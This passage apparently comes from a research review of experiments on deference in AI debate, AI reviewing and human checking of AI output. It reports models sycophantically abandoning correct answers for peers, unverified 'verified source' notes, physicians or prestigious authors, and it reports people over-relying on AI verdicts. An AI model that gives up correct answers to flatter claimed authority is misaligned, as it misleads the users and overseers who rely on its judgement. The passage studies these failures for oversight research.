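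Judges can mislead one another too. Carro and colleagues had groups of judges discuss a debate before deciding. In groups of similar judges, those in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. This happened even when the judges with the right answer had been more confident. In more varied groups, the pattern reversed.

### Copies that trust each other more than themselves

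*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measures this kind of deference in debates without a judge. Five copies of a model answer a question. Each copy then reads its own answer, labelled as its own, and one other copy's answer, labelled as another agent's, and answers again. Among cases where the two initial answers differ, conformity is the share in which the copy switches to the other's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it keeps its own. The two can add up to less than 1 because a copy sometimes gives a third answer.

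A copy may switch because it already half believed the other answer, or because of the label. To separate the two, Choi and colleagues model a copy's beliefs as a list of positive numbers α, one for each possible answer. The probability that it gives an answer is that answer's number divided by the total. Reading the two earlier answers adds a weight w_self to the copy's own answer and a weight w_peer to the other's. If T is the new total,

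conformity = (α_peer + w_peer)/T and obstinacy = (α_self + w_self)/T,

so the gap between them is

(α_peer − α_self)/T + (w_peer − w_self)/T.

The first term is a difference in belief and the second is the effect of the labels. When the researchers remove the labels and shuffle the answers, the copy can no longer treat the answers differently based on who gave them, so the weights should be equal and the second term should disappear. Subtracting the anonymous gap from the labelled gap therefore leaves (w_peer − w_self)/T, which they call the identity bias coefficient. The coefficient is positive if the copy favours its peer and negative if it favours itself.

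Suppose a copy's beliefs are 5 for its own answer, 3 for its peer's and 2 for all others, and the labels lead it to add 1 to its own answer and 3 to its peer's. Those two answers then have 6 of the 14 points each, so the copy is as likely to switch to its peer's answer as to keep its own. If it had added 2 to each instead, it would stay 50% of the time and switch 36% of the time. The coefficient is 2/14, or about 0.14.

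The researchers tested five models on graduate-level science, professional medicine, sentence completion and school mathematics. The table shows the results for medicine.

| Model | Switched / stayed, with labels | Switched / stayed, anonymous | Identity bias coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% / 39% | 39% / 55% | 0.31 |
| Mistral 7B | 40% / 49% | 41% / 48% | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% / 27% | 50% / 47% | 0.41 |
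| Qwen2.5 32B | 80% / 19% | 51% / 49% | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 62% / 38% | 51% / 47% | 0.20 |

Across all four tasks, 18 of the 20 coefficients were positive, and both negative ones were Mistral's. The peer was a copy of the same model, so there was no reason to think its answer was more likely to be right. In one example, a Llama copy correctly traced an infant's diarrhoea to a temporary lack of the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Its peer also blamed milk sugar but chose the option for fructose intolerance. The first copy repeated its correct reasoning, mentioned the peer's opinion and switched to the wrong option. It kept the correct option when the labels were removed.

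Small coefficients mean little, because chance alone can produce a sizeable gap between the shares of copies that switch and stay. In the anonymous version, copies aren't told which answer was their own, so any gap should be due to chance, yet Llama's is 16 points. Qwen's coefficients are too large to be explained by chance, but part of them may not be due to the labels. The labelled prompt always puts the copy's own answer first and then includes an instruction to consider the other agents' opinions, while the anonymous prompt uses a random order. Some copies may have switched because of the order or the instruction. Swapping the labels would show how large this effect is, because only the words "your opinion" and "other agent" would change places.

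### What anonymity does not fix

Anonymity reduced harmful switches more than helpful ones. When copies of Qwen2.5 32B debated medical questions, the rate of switching from a right answer to a peer's wrong one fell by 64.3%, while the rate of switching from a wrong answer to a right one fell by only 14.9%. But the accuracy of the final majority vote barely changed in the three models for which Choi and colleagues compared it.

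They explain this with their model. Suppose each copy gives the right answer with probability p. The answers it reads come from copies that are also right with probability p, so on average the right answer gets a share p of whatever weight W the copy adds. If T is now the total before reading, the new probability is on average

(pT + pW)/(T + W) = p.

No way of dividing trust between copies of a model can raise their average accuracy, because the weights cancel. The proof assumes that all copies hold the same beliefs and that a good argument adds no more weight than a bad one. Discussion can therefore help only if some participants know more than others or if they can recognise the better argument.

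If one participant knows more than the other, hiding names could remove useful evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an expert is right 95% of the time and another model 70%. If their errors are independent, then when they disagree, the expert is about 8 times as likely to be right as the other model (19 × 3/7). A model that knows which answer is the expert's should nearly always choose it, while a model that can't follow the arguments and doesn't know who wrote them has to guess.

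Choi and colleagues instructed copies of Qwen2.5 7B to play different roles, including a doctor and a general assistant. On medical questions, the other copies switched to the doctor's answer in 52% of disagreements and to the assistant's in 64%. Hiding who gave each answer cut both figures by a third. But telling a model to act as a doctor doesn't give it medical knowledge, and both roles scored about 80% on the test. Since the doctor had no more expertise than the assistant, the experiment can't show what would be lost by hiding a real expert's identity. A developer who has measured each model's accuracy could keep the useful part of the label by showing that record instead of a name or role.

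### A note from a "verified source"

Models also defer to sources that aren't taking part in the discussion. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions, then added the note "According to the verified source, the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to the wrong answer on 0.6% of the questions it had answered correctly without the note, though the researchers' program could read only 77% of its replies. The other seven models switched on 45% to 88% of such questions. In the five open models, a hedged suggestion had the least effect and the word "verified" had the most.

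In the story debates, the program added the mark after finding the words in the text, and the debater had no control over it. In the trivia experiment, "verified" was a word in the prompt, and no one had verified anything. A developer who teaches models to trust such a mark must therefore make sure that a debater or a web page can't write it.

Kumar and Chopra compared this note with a user who claims to be a domain expert and is "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer. The source's note raised GPT-5.4's rate of wrong answers by 34.5 percentage points, while the user's claim lowered it by 3.1. For Grok 4.20, the note raised the rate by 79.6 points and the user's claim raised it by 0.8. These two models had apparently learned to resist users but not sources. The user swayed Qwen3.5 and the two OLMo models nearly as easily as the source did.

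To find out whether the two kinds of deference are separate inside a model, the researchers used the numbers with which it represents the text it is reading. They averaged the difference that a wrong source's note makes to these numbers, which gives a direction v, scaled to length 1. From the model's internal state h, they then removed the part along that direction:

h′ = h − (h · v)v.

They did the same for the user's claim. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the model followed the wrong answer after each removal.

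| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answer from a source | Wrong answer from a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction did little to stop models from following sources, so developers can't assume that training against flattery also protects a model from false citations. But deference to users and deference to sources are only partly separate. In OLMo 3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user direction did. The two directions also point almost the same way in every model, perhaps because both mostly record that someone has endorsed an answer.

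*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) studied three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Adding the effect of a physician's hint on a particular question to the model's state made the model switch answers in 63% to 82% of cases. Adding the hint's average effect over many questions made almost no difference. These results may not hold for other models.

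### When deferring is the right policy

One objection to these experiments is that a sensible reader also defers to a verified source. Kumar and Chopra count only questions on which the model was right and the source wrong, so deferring could only hurt. But if a question has two possible answers and the errors are independent, a model that is right 80% of the time should always follow a source that is right 95% of the time, even though it will be wrong on every question the experimenters count.

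A model that is more accurate than the source should keep its own answer. Grok 4.20 got about 91% of the questions right without a note, then abandoned 87.5% of those answers. Switching makes sense only if "verified" means right more than 91% of the time, and the prompt didn't establish that.

A fairer test also includes sources that are right. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, each followed by one line saying which option a person thinks is correct. The person held one of four ranks and was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The table shows the accuracy of an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1 on the medical questions. Without the added line, it scored 54.3%.

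| Person giving the hint | Accuracy when the hint is right | Accuracy when the hint is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

If the physician is right with probability r, the model's accuracy with the hint is 92.4r + 18.7(1 − r) percent. This exceeds 54.3% whenever r is above 0.48. A physician who was right 90% of the time would raise the model's accuracy to 85%. So not all of this deference is a flaw, despite the poor results in the last column. Mammen and colleagues treat the model's growing confidence in the physician's wrong answers as a danger, though one would expect the same of anyone who trusts a source and cannot tell that it has made a mistake.

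The model's response to students is harder to defend. A correct hint from a first-year student lowered its accuracy by almost 13 points. Moving away from an answer because a first-year student suggested it would be reasonable only if first-year students did worse than chance, so the model seems to have treated low rank as evidence against an answer.

The experiment probably makes deference look more useful than it is. The researchers read the model's choice directly from the probabilities of the answer letters, so the model could not write out its reasoning first. Some reasoning models scored barely above chance, and a model that is guessing should defer to almost anyone. If it could reason before answering, it would be right more often and should defer less.

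Reasoning doesn't always prevent the mistake, however. In an example from Joswin and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B had to predict what a urine test would show for a diabetic patient who had fruity breath after three days without insulin. The model worked out that bicarbonate would be low and chose the matching option. When a physician endorsed another option, the model wrote the same reasoning but chose the physician's option, in which bicarbonate is high. A physician's good record can't justify this choice, because the model already had an argument against the endorsed answer and gave no reason to doubt that argument.

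### Whether models adjust to a track record

A model that sees only a rank or the word "verified" has to guess how reliable the source is. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave models that information. In October 2026 they tested seven models on 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or do without it. The instructions stated the probabilities and costs, and the models saw outcomes along the way, so the researchers could calculate which choice had the lowest expected cost at every step.

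GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios, while the other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. When those models made mistakes, they had usually noticed the partner's record. In 36 pairs of cases, the researchers varied the partner's history or the process behind it. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its choice in exactly the pairs where it should have, but it got both choices right in only 86% of pairs. For example, an ordinary contract was cheapest after a partner had succeeded, and a contract that tied pay to performance was cheapest after a failure. Sonnet chose the performance contract after a success and an even more expensive guarantee after a failure. It was right to choose more protection after a failure, but it bought too much both times.

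Several models also tested their partner too often. In 32 scenarios, a test cost more than it was worth, but Sonnet bought the test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. One such test cost 0.30 units and reduced the expected loss by 0.046. More than half of the unnecessary tests would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have changed the next decision. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, skipped 8 of 42 tests that were worth buying.

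Models were often worse at building a record of an adviser's accuracy through ordinary work than at buying similar information directly. In one scenario, two advisers each recommend a shipping route. Reserving both routes is slightly cheaper at first, but the model then learns only whether at least one of them worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which lowers the expected cost over all three rounds from 9.28 to 8.68. Sonnet and Haiku reserved both routes. In seven settings where the researchers offered similar information as an explicit audit, Sonnet bought the audit every time but never chose the more informative way of dividing the work.

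Chu and Huang then told the models the exact probability that a partner was reliable, given everything that had happened so far. This corrected six of Haiku's eight mistakes in one set of decisions but led to five new ones, which suggests that knowing how reliable a source is doesn't help a model much if it can't work out how to use that information.

These scenarios are much simpler than a debate, where nobody states how often each participant is right. They also don't show whether a model that handles stated probabilities well would resist an unsupported claim of verification, because no model took both tests. Kumar and Chopra propose an experiment that would come closer. A tool would return the same claim under different source labels, and the experimenters would separately vary whether the claim is true. Adding the source's past results to some prompts would show whether a model defers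 more to a source that has been right 95 times out of 100 than to one that has been right 60 times out of 100 but calls itself verified.

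## People checking work they are told came from an AI or a human

Organisations that use AI for grading, diagnosis or fact-checking often count on a person to catch its mistakes. That person usually knows the work came from an AI and has some idea of how often the AI is right. The same person can over-rely on the AI in some cases and under-rely on it in others. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer that the person would have rejected without the AI. Under-reliance means rejecting a right answer, or making too little use of it.

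### A wrong mark from a colleague or an algorithm

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether teachers would correct a mark that was plainly wrong. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, a list stating which of its five parts were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an algorithmic grading system had given it. The 5 was too harsh in one version of the exercise, where four parts were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one part was correct and the fair mark was 2.

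Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the outcome was the gap between that mark and the fair one. The gap was 3 points for a teacher who kept the 5 and 0 for one who fully corrected it.

| Error in the mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "algorithm" | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

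When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it by 0.30 points less if they thought it came from an algorithm, which is 22% of the gap under the "colleague" label. That estimate adjusts for the teachers' subject, county and background, and the raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, but the interval around that estimate includes effects of 0.30 points in either direction. A joint analysis did find that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks.

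The teachers' marks seem to have moved towards the 5 they were shown, whoever had supposedly chosen it, and this was a bigger problem than the label. They could read the fair mark off the list, yet even with a colleague's harsh mark they left almost half the error in place, and they left more when the mark was lenient.

Goulas and colleagues explain the effect of the AI label mainly by saying that a strict algorithm seems competent, so teachers leave its mark unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's, whether the marks were harsh or lenient. If teachers deferred to ability, the AI label should have made them correct more. The teachers also gave these ratings after marking, so they may have adjusted them to match what they had just done. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, told Dolan that "distrust didn't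 make them more vigilant" (*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, 2026).

The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and the others are uncertain, but nothing suggests that familiarity with technology makes people better checkers.

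### The same bad argument under five labels

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found a bias in favour of human authors. In the study, 505 people in the United States read 32 comments on news articles, half of which contained a logical fallacy. In one of the fallacious comments, the commenter argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal for a long time, so people should stick to the tradition. Participants rated each comment's logical accuracy on a five-point scale. Each participant saw either one source label on all 32 comments or no labels.

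| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Sound comments averaged 3.84, with little difference between labels. People rated them about 1.4 points higher than fallacious comments when there was no label, but only about 0.5 points higher when the label was "human." The AI label changed ratings little, so people were rating humans more generously rather than rating the AI more harshly. They also spent about three minutes less on the task when a human came first in the label, and were just as confident in their ratings.

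Word order in the mixed labels mattered because participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas polished by an AI, and "AI with human assistance" to mean the reverse. People had written every comment with AI assistance, so "human with AI assistance" was accurate, even though it was one of the labels that misled readers most.

The teachers were more willing to correct a colleague than an algorithm, while these readers were more willing to accept a bad argument from a person than from an AI. There is evidently no general rule that people trust AI more, or less, than they trust each other.

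Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the labels hardly changed the models' ratings. That doesn't make the models better judges of an argument, since a judge that gave every comment the same rating would also be unaffected by labels. Gemini rated sound comments 1.24 points above fallacious ones, GPT-5.2 0.70 points and Claude 0.66. These gaps were all smaller than the gap among people who saw no label, though the models may use the scale differently.

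Nahar and colleagues limit their conclusion to short comments with logical fallacies, and AI judges may behave differently on other tasks. The models rated one comment at a time, and each comment contained everything they needed to find the fallacy. In Haverals and Martin's literary comparison, the labels "human" and "AI" swayed AI judges more than they swayed people, the opposite of what happened with fallacies. The form of the question also matters. In the experiment by Saraf and colleagues, model names shifted votes for the best blog post much more than they shifted separate ratings.

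### Evaluators who know that the AI is usually right

The teachers had no information about the algorithm's accuracy, but evaluators in the two experiments in *Confirmation bias* knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions, each of which had two possible answers. The questions came from contract law, evidence law, medicine or Lojban, an invented language, so few people could answer from what they knew.

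In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. GPT-3.5 had got three of the four right when the researchers asked it directly. Participants' first guesses were right 55% of the time. They then questioned the model freely for about seven minutes per question. Half also read two arguments that the model had written, one for each answer. Final accuracy was 69% without the arguments and 73% with them. Someone who accepted the model's original answer every time would have scored 75%.

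Each person had one question on which that original answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 (37.5%) got it right in the end. In 20 of these cases the model gave the right answer during the conversation, and 12 more were due to slips, prior knowledge, outside help or luck. Only the other 40 people drew out a contradiction or pieced the answer together from the model's replies.

Overall accuracy of 71% implies that people were right on about 82% of the questions the model had answered correctly. They abandoned or stayed undecided about roughly 100 right answers while correcting 72 wrong ones. They trusted too many of the model's wrong answers and too few of its right ones, and were less accurate overall than someone who accepted every answer without checking.

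Reading arguments for both answers made people move less towards the model's answer. It also raised their accuracy when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

The second experiment gave people much better ways to check answers. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For every question, participants estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. For a translation into Lojban, for example, one research question was about the exact meaning of "klaku", which participants could find in a dictionary.

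Participants' accuracy was 73% with the research questions and 74% without them. The research questions made no significant difference on the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. A score of 74% is about 35.5 out of 48, and GPT-4 got 36, so participants must on average have rejected at least as many right answers as they corrected wrong ones.

Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many found nothing that contradicted the answer and took this as confirmation. "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct," one person wrote about a wrong answer.

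Finding no contradiction is only weak evidence that an answer is right if the search would probably have missed one. Suppose a search finds a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and, misleadingly, for 5% of right ones. Finding none then raises the probability that the AI is right from 75% to only 80%, while finding one lowers it to 33%. Averaged over the wrong answers, confidence should fall from 75% to about 66%, but in the experiment it rose. Either people treated empty searches and partial support as stronger evidence than they were, or the sources they found backed the same wrong answers that GPT-4 gave. Offering later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent the rise.

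Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. This group was very small and recruited separately. Still, seeing GPT-4's answer seems to have brought the scores of both weak and strong participants closer to GPT-4's own.

The research questions GPT-4 suggested may have failed because most were poor. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 answered wrongly, domain experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Following the others took time and tended to produce more empty searches.

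Checking may also explain less of an earlier success than it seemed to. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either the model or people working alone. A reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more messages with the model were less often right. This may be because harder questions take longer, but the same pattern would appear if people answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That approach is sensible while people know things the model doesn't, but it helps less as models learn more.

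### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind varied which parts of an AI's work people saw (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). Participants judged whether a sentence from one of Gemini's replies was accurate, and the reference answer was the majority vote of three trained fact-checkers. An AI fact-checker ran 50 times on each sentence, each time splitting it into claims, searching the web, selecting quotations, explaining what they showed and giving a verdict. The AI's final answer was the majority verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

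The researchers focused on 280 sentences for which this confidence was 0.62 or lower. The AI's verdict was right on 60.5% of them. Ten separate groups of online workers rated such sentences. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows the percentage of correct ratings for three of the groups.

| Shown to raters | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 sentences |
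|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3 | 61.5 | 67.3 |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| The same, plus the explanation and verdict | 86 | about 45 | 69.8 |

The figure of 45 can be calculated from the other two in its row and the AI's accuracy. When raters saw the AI's verdict and explanation, they did much better where the AI was right and much worse where it was wrong. Quotations alone helped less where the AI was right but did no harm where it was wrong, and they were the only form of help that clearly raised accuracy overall. The AI may have found the right passage but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, so its evidence can be useful even when its verdict is not.

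Showing the AI's confidence didn't stop raters from over-relying on it. Raters who saw everything were right 84% of the time when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their odds of rating correctly were about half what they were without help, even though every one of these sentences had a low confidence score. Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw a verdict and a confidence score without any evidence. In another experiment, the researchers doubled the pay of raters who reached 80% accuracy, but those who saw the verdict and explanation still over-relied on them.

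One group saw two complete analyses that argued for opposite verdicts. These raters didn't over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than raters without help, even where the AI was right. They had twice as much text to read and may have ignored it. The AI also hadn't been trained to argue for a given side.

### Letting measured confidence decide who judges

Jain and colleagues made better use of the confidence score by hiding it from the raters and using it to decide which sentences they should judge. If the AI's confidence was above 0.62, its verdict stood. Otherwise, the raters' majority vote replaced it.

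The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, and the majority of unaided raters on 80.6%. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, however, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Handing those over gains about

280 × (0.713 − 0.605) ≈ 30 sentences,

which raises the total to 89.3%. This is the rule that a check should overrule a source only if it is more accurate, applied separately to sentences on which the source is strong and sentences on which it is weak. The AI's overall record would have told a developer never to listen to the raters.

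When the raters also saw the search results and quotations, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%. Part of that gain probably came from practice, because people could repeat the task. In a later round with practised raters, the combined accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the quotations. Help that works for beginners may hinder the same people a few weeks later. In this later round, showing raters the full output, with verdict and confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

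The researchers also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new sentences. A more basic limit is that people never see the mistakes the AI makes confidently. The AI made about 236 mistakes, and only about 111 of them were on the 280 sentences that people judged. A developer has to check some of the verdicts that the rule accepts to find out whether the confidence score is still reliable.

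### Help that makes people check

Explanations seem to persuade people to follow an AI's advice more than they help people check it. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI advice. Adding explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If the AI is right with probability p, explanations help on average when 4.3p is greater than 4.6(1 − p), or when p is above about 0.52. Most AI systems worth consulting are right more often than that, so a trial that reports only average accuracy will usually show a benefit from explanations, even though they make reviewers worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

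People who resist the AI's influence don't necessarily use it well either. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated them as independent of their own information, as if two readings of the same scan were two separate tests. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless such errors can be corrected, it is best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by the AI. The DeepMind rule divides the work similarly, except for the quotations.

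In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own information. People also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A displayed confidence score can therefore reduce checking even among people who don't trust the AI enough.

Across these experiments, people deferred most when they saw a conclusion with reasons to believe it, such as an explanation or a confidence score. They checked best when they saw material that could count against the AI and that they could judge for themselves, such as a quotation from a web page. Arguments for both sides made people defer less but only sometimes made them more accurate. Suggestions for research helped only if following them was likely to expose a mistake, and following most of GPT-4's suggestions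 wasn't likely to do that.

Good evidence may not protect people from a wrong verdict shown beside it. The 5 influenced the Greek teachers even though they had a complete list of what was right and wrong in the exercise. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an AI if they had to decide before seeing its advice. Participants in both confirmation-bias experiments answered first and still deferred, but their first answers were little better than guesses. A first judgement probably protects people only if they have something to base it on, as the teachers did. Asking teachers to mark the exercise from the list before they see the 5 would test this.

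## Papers reviewed by AI models that can see the authors' names

Many scientific journals and conferences hide authors' names from reviewers so that a paper's reception doesn't depend on who wrote it. AI models now write some of the reviews, and most models researchers have tested rate a paper higher when it comes with a prestigious name.

### Human reviewers and famous authors

Reviewers can see who wrote a paper in single-blind review but not in double-blind review. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) compared the two at a conference on web search and data mining. Nearly all of the 500 papers got four reviews, two from people who saw the authors' names and two from people who didn't. Among papers that the blind reviewers had scored equally, the odds of a positive review from someone who saw the names were 1.63 times as high for papers with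 a famous author, 1.58 times as high for papers from a top university and 2.10 times as high for papers from a top company. Multiplying the odds by 1.63 raises a 30% chance to 41%.

These multipliers may be too high. Two blind reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, so their average is a rough measure of quality. If famous authors' papers were better in ways that the blind reviewers missed, the other reviewers could have scored them higher without being swayed by the names.

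Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided this problem by sending every reviewer the same manuscript. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, a former doctoral student with 42 citations. Rejection was recommended by 23% of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 48% of those who saw no name, and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's.

### The same manuscript under different names

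Researchers audit AI reviewers by submitting the same manuscript repeatedly and changing only the author's name or university. The model keeps no memory of earlier requests, so it can review one paper thousands of times.

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o mini about ten papers from PNAS, a leading journal. They attributed each paper to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities nearby. Affiliation with a little-known university lowered the model's quality scores by 1.0% when it acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. It also raised the share of reviews recommending rejection by 0.5 percentage points, from an average of 6.7%. These effects are small, but PNAS had already accepted all ten papers, so few were close to rejection.

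Famous names had a larger effect in economics. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four models rate 330 papers under 20 names, under six universities and with no author information, 8,910 versions in all. On a six-point scale, GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher under the names of top male economists than with no name. That is more than the difference between its ratings of papers from the 25 highest-ranked journals and papers from journals ranked 51 to 75. Randomly generated names made no detectable difference. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the only model that didn't favour famous economists, but all four favoured MIT and Harvard.

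Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, tested nine models on 252 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They compared each paper's ratings under eight highly ranked universities with its ratings under eight lower-ranked ones. For seven of the models they also calculated a rating from the probabilities behind the written number:

token rating = Σ r · P(r),

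where P(r) is the probability that the model gives to writing the rating r. A model that puts 60% on a 6 and 40% on a 7 writes "6", but its token rating is 6.4.

The researchers describe the token ratings as evidence of a hidden bias. With Ministral 8B, the stronger university won 4.3% of comparisons of accepted papers by written rating and 68.6% by token rating. However, most of the written ratings were ties, which the table leaves out of the win rates.

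| Model | Written ratings that tied | Stronger university's share of the rest | Token ratings that tied | Stronger university's share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 94.2% | 74% | 4.8% | 72% |
| Mistral Small | 80.5% | 72% | 4.9% | 69% |
| QwQ 32B | 67.5% | 70% | 20.5% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 61% | 15.5% | 67% |

The token ratings mainly break ties in the written whole-number ratings. They show that the preference for strong universities affects many more papers than the written ratings alone would indicate, but they don't show that the preference is more consistent than it is in the written ratings.

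Near an acceptance threshold, even a small preference can change a decision. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added a stronger university to papers that Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had rated without author information, 16.7% of rejected papers rose above the threshold and 10.3% of accepted ones fell below it. With a weaker university, the figures were 10.3% and 17.5%. Much of this movement was unrelated to prestige, since about one in ten accepted papers fell below the threshold even with a stronger university.

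Newer models still respond to reputation. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, gave five recent models 600 submissions to ICLR 2026 and described the author either as little established or as a well-known senior researcher with over 100,000 citations. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol rated the senior researcher's papers higher, by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10 with two-point steps. Claude Opus 5 raised its ratings by 0.5 points on average, which is equivalent to raising one rating in four by one step.

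Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two open models review 165 ICLR papers and found no effect of affiliation. Neither model's average scores for high-prestige and low-prestige affiliations differed by more than 0.06 points. But the models gave nearly every paper between 7 and 8, including papers that human reviewers had scored 3.4 on average, and they found only 12.1% of the errors that Alharbi had planted. Their scores seem to have depended little on anything that distinguishes one paper from another, so the lack of an affiliation effect is weak evidence that they review papers fairly.

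### Whether prestige predicts quality

Howell and colleagues argue that prestige carried no information in their audit because the manuscripts were identical. But a reviewer wouldn't know that, and giving some credit for a university's name is reasonable if its researchers usually write better papers. An audit shows that names affect reviews, but we can't call this a mistake without knowing how well names predict a paper's quality.

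Authors' affiliations do seem to predict a paper's ratings slightly. Zhao and colleagues sorted institutions into ten tiers of prestige and looked at human ratings of ICLR papers with no public preprint, so the reviewers probably couldn't identify the authors. Ratings rose by about 0.05 points per tier, or 0.45 points from the bottom tier to the top. That is a small difference on a ten-point scale, and ratings vary much more within a tier.

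Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, examined whether prestige predicts anything that reviewers miss. At ICLR, the area chair who oversees a paper's reviews decides whether to accept it if it is borderline, meaning its scores are middling. From 2019 to 2025, area chairs accepted borderline papers without an author from a top-25 institution slightly less often than other papers with the same scores. The gap was 3.4 percentage points for papers with a public preprint and 0.2 points for the rest, so it probably comes more from knowing who the authors are than from anything in the anonymous manuscript.

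Accepted papers from other institutions later drew slightly fewer citations than papers from top institutions with the same scores. They should have done better if area chairs had held their authors to a higher standard. Prestige may predict quality that the reviews missed, or well-known authors may just attract more citations for equally good work. An outcome that fame can't influence, such as whether a result replicates, would be a better test.

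Even if prestige is informative, a model may be wrong about what prestige predicts. Howell and colleagues had a related model, GPT-4.1 nano, invent CVs for the authors in their experiment, and it listed those at prestigious universities as tenured far more often. In reality, tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions.

### How much a name should count after reading

Yudkowsky's point about authority applies here too: once a reviewer has read the paper, the author's name should count for less. How much less depends on how reliable the reading is. Let g be the average difference in quality between two groups of authors, and let ρ be the correlation between two independent reviews of the same paper. Suppose quality and reviewers' errors both follow bell curves, with the same spread in each group. If a paper from each group gets the same average score from n blind reviews,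 the best estimate of the remaining difference between them is

g · (1 − ρ) / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

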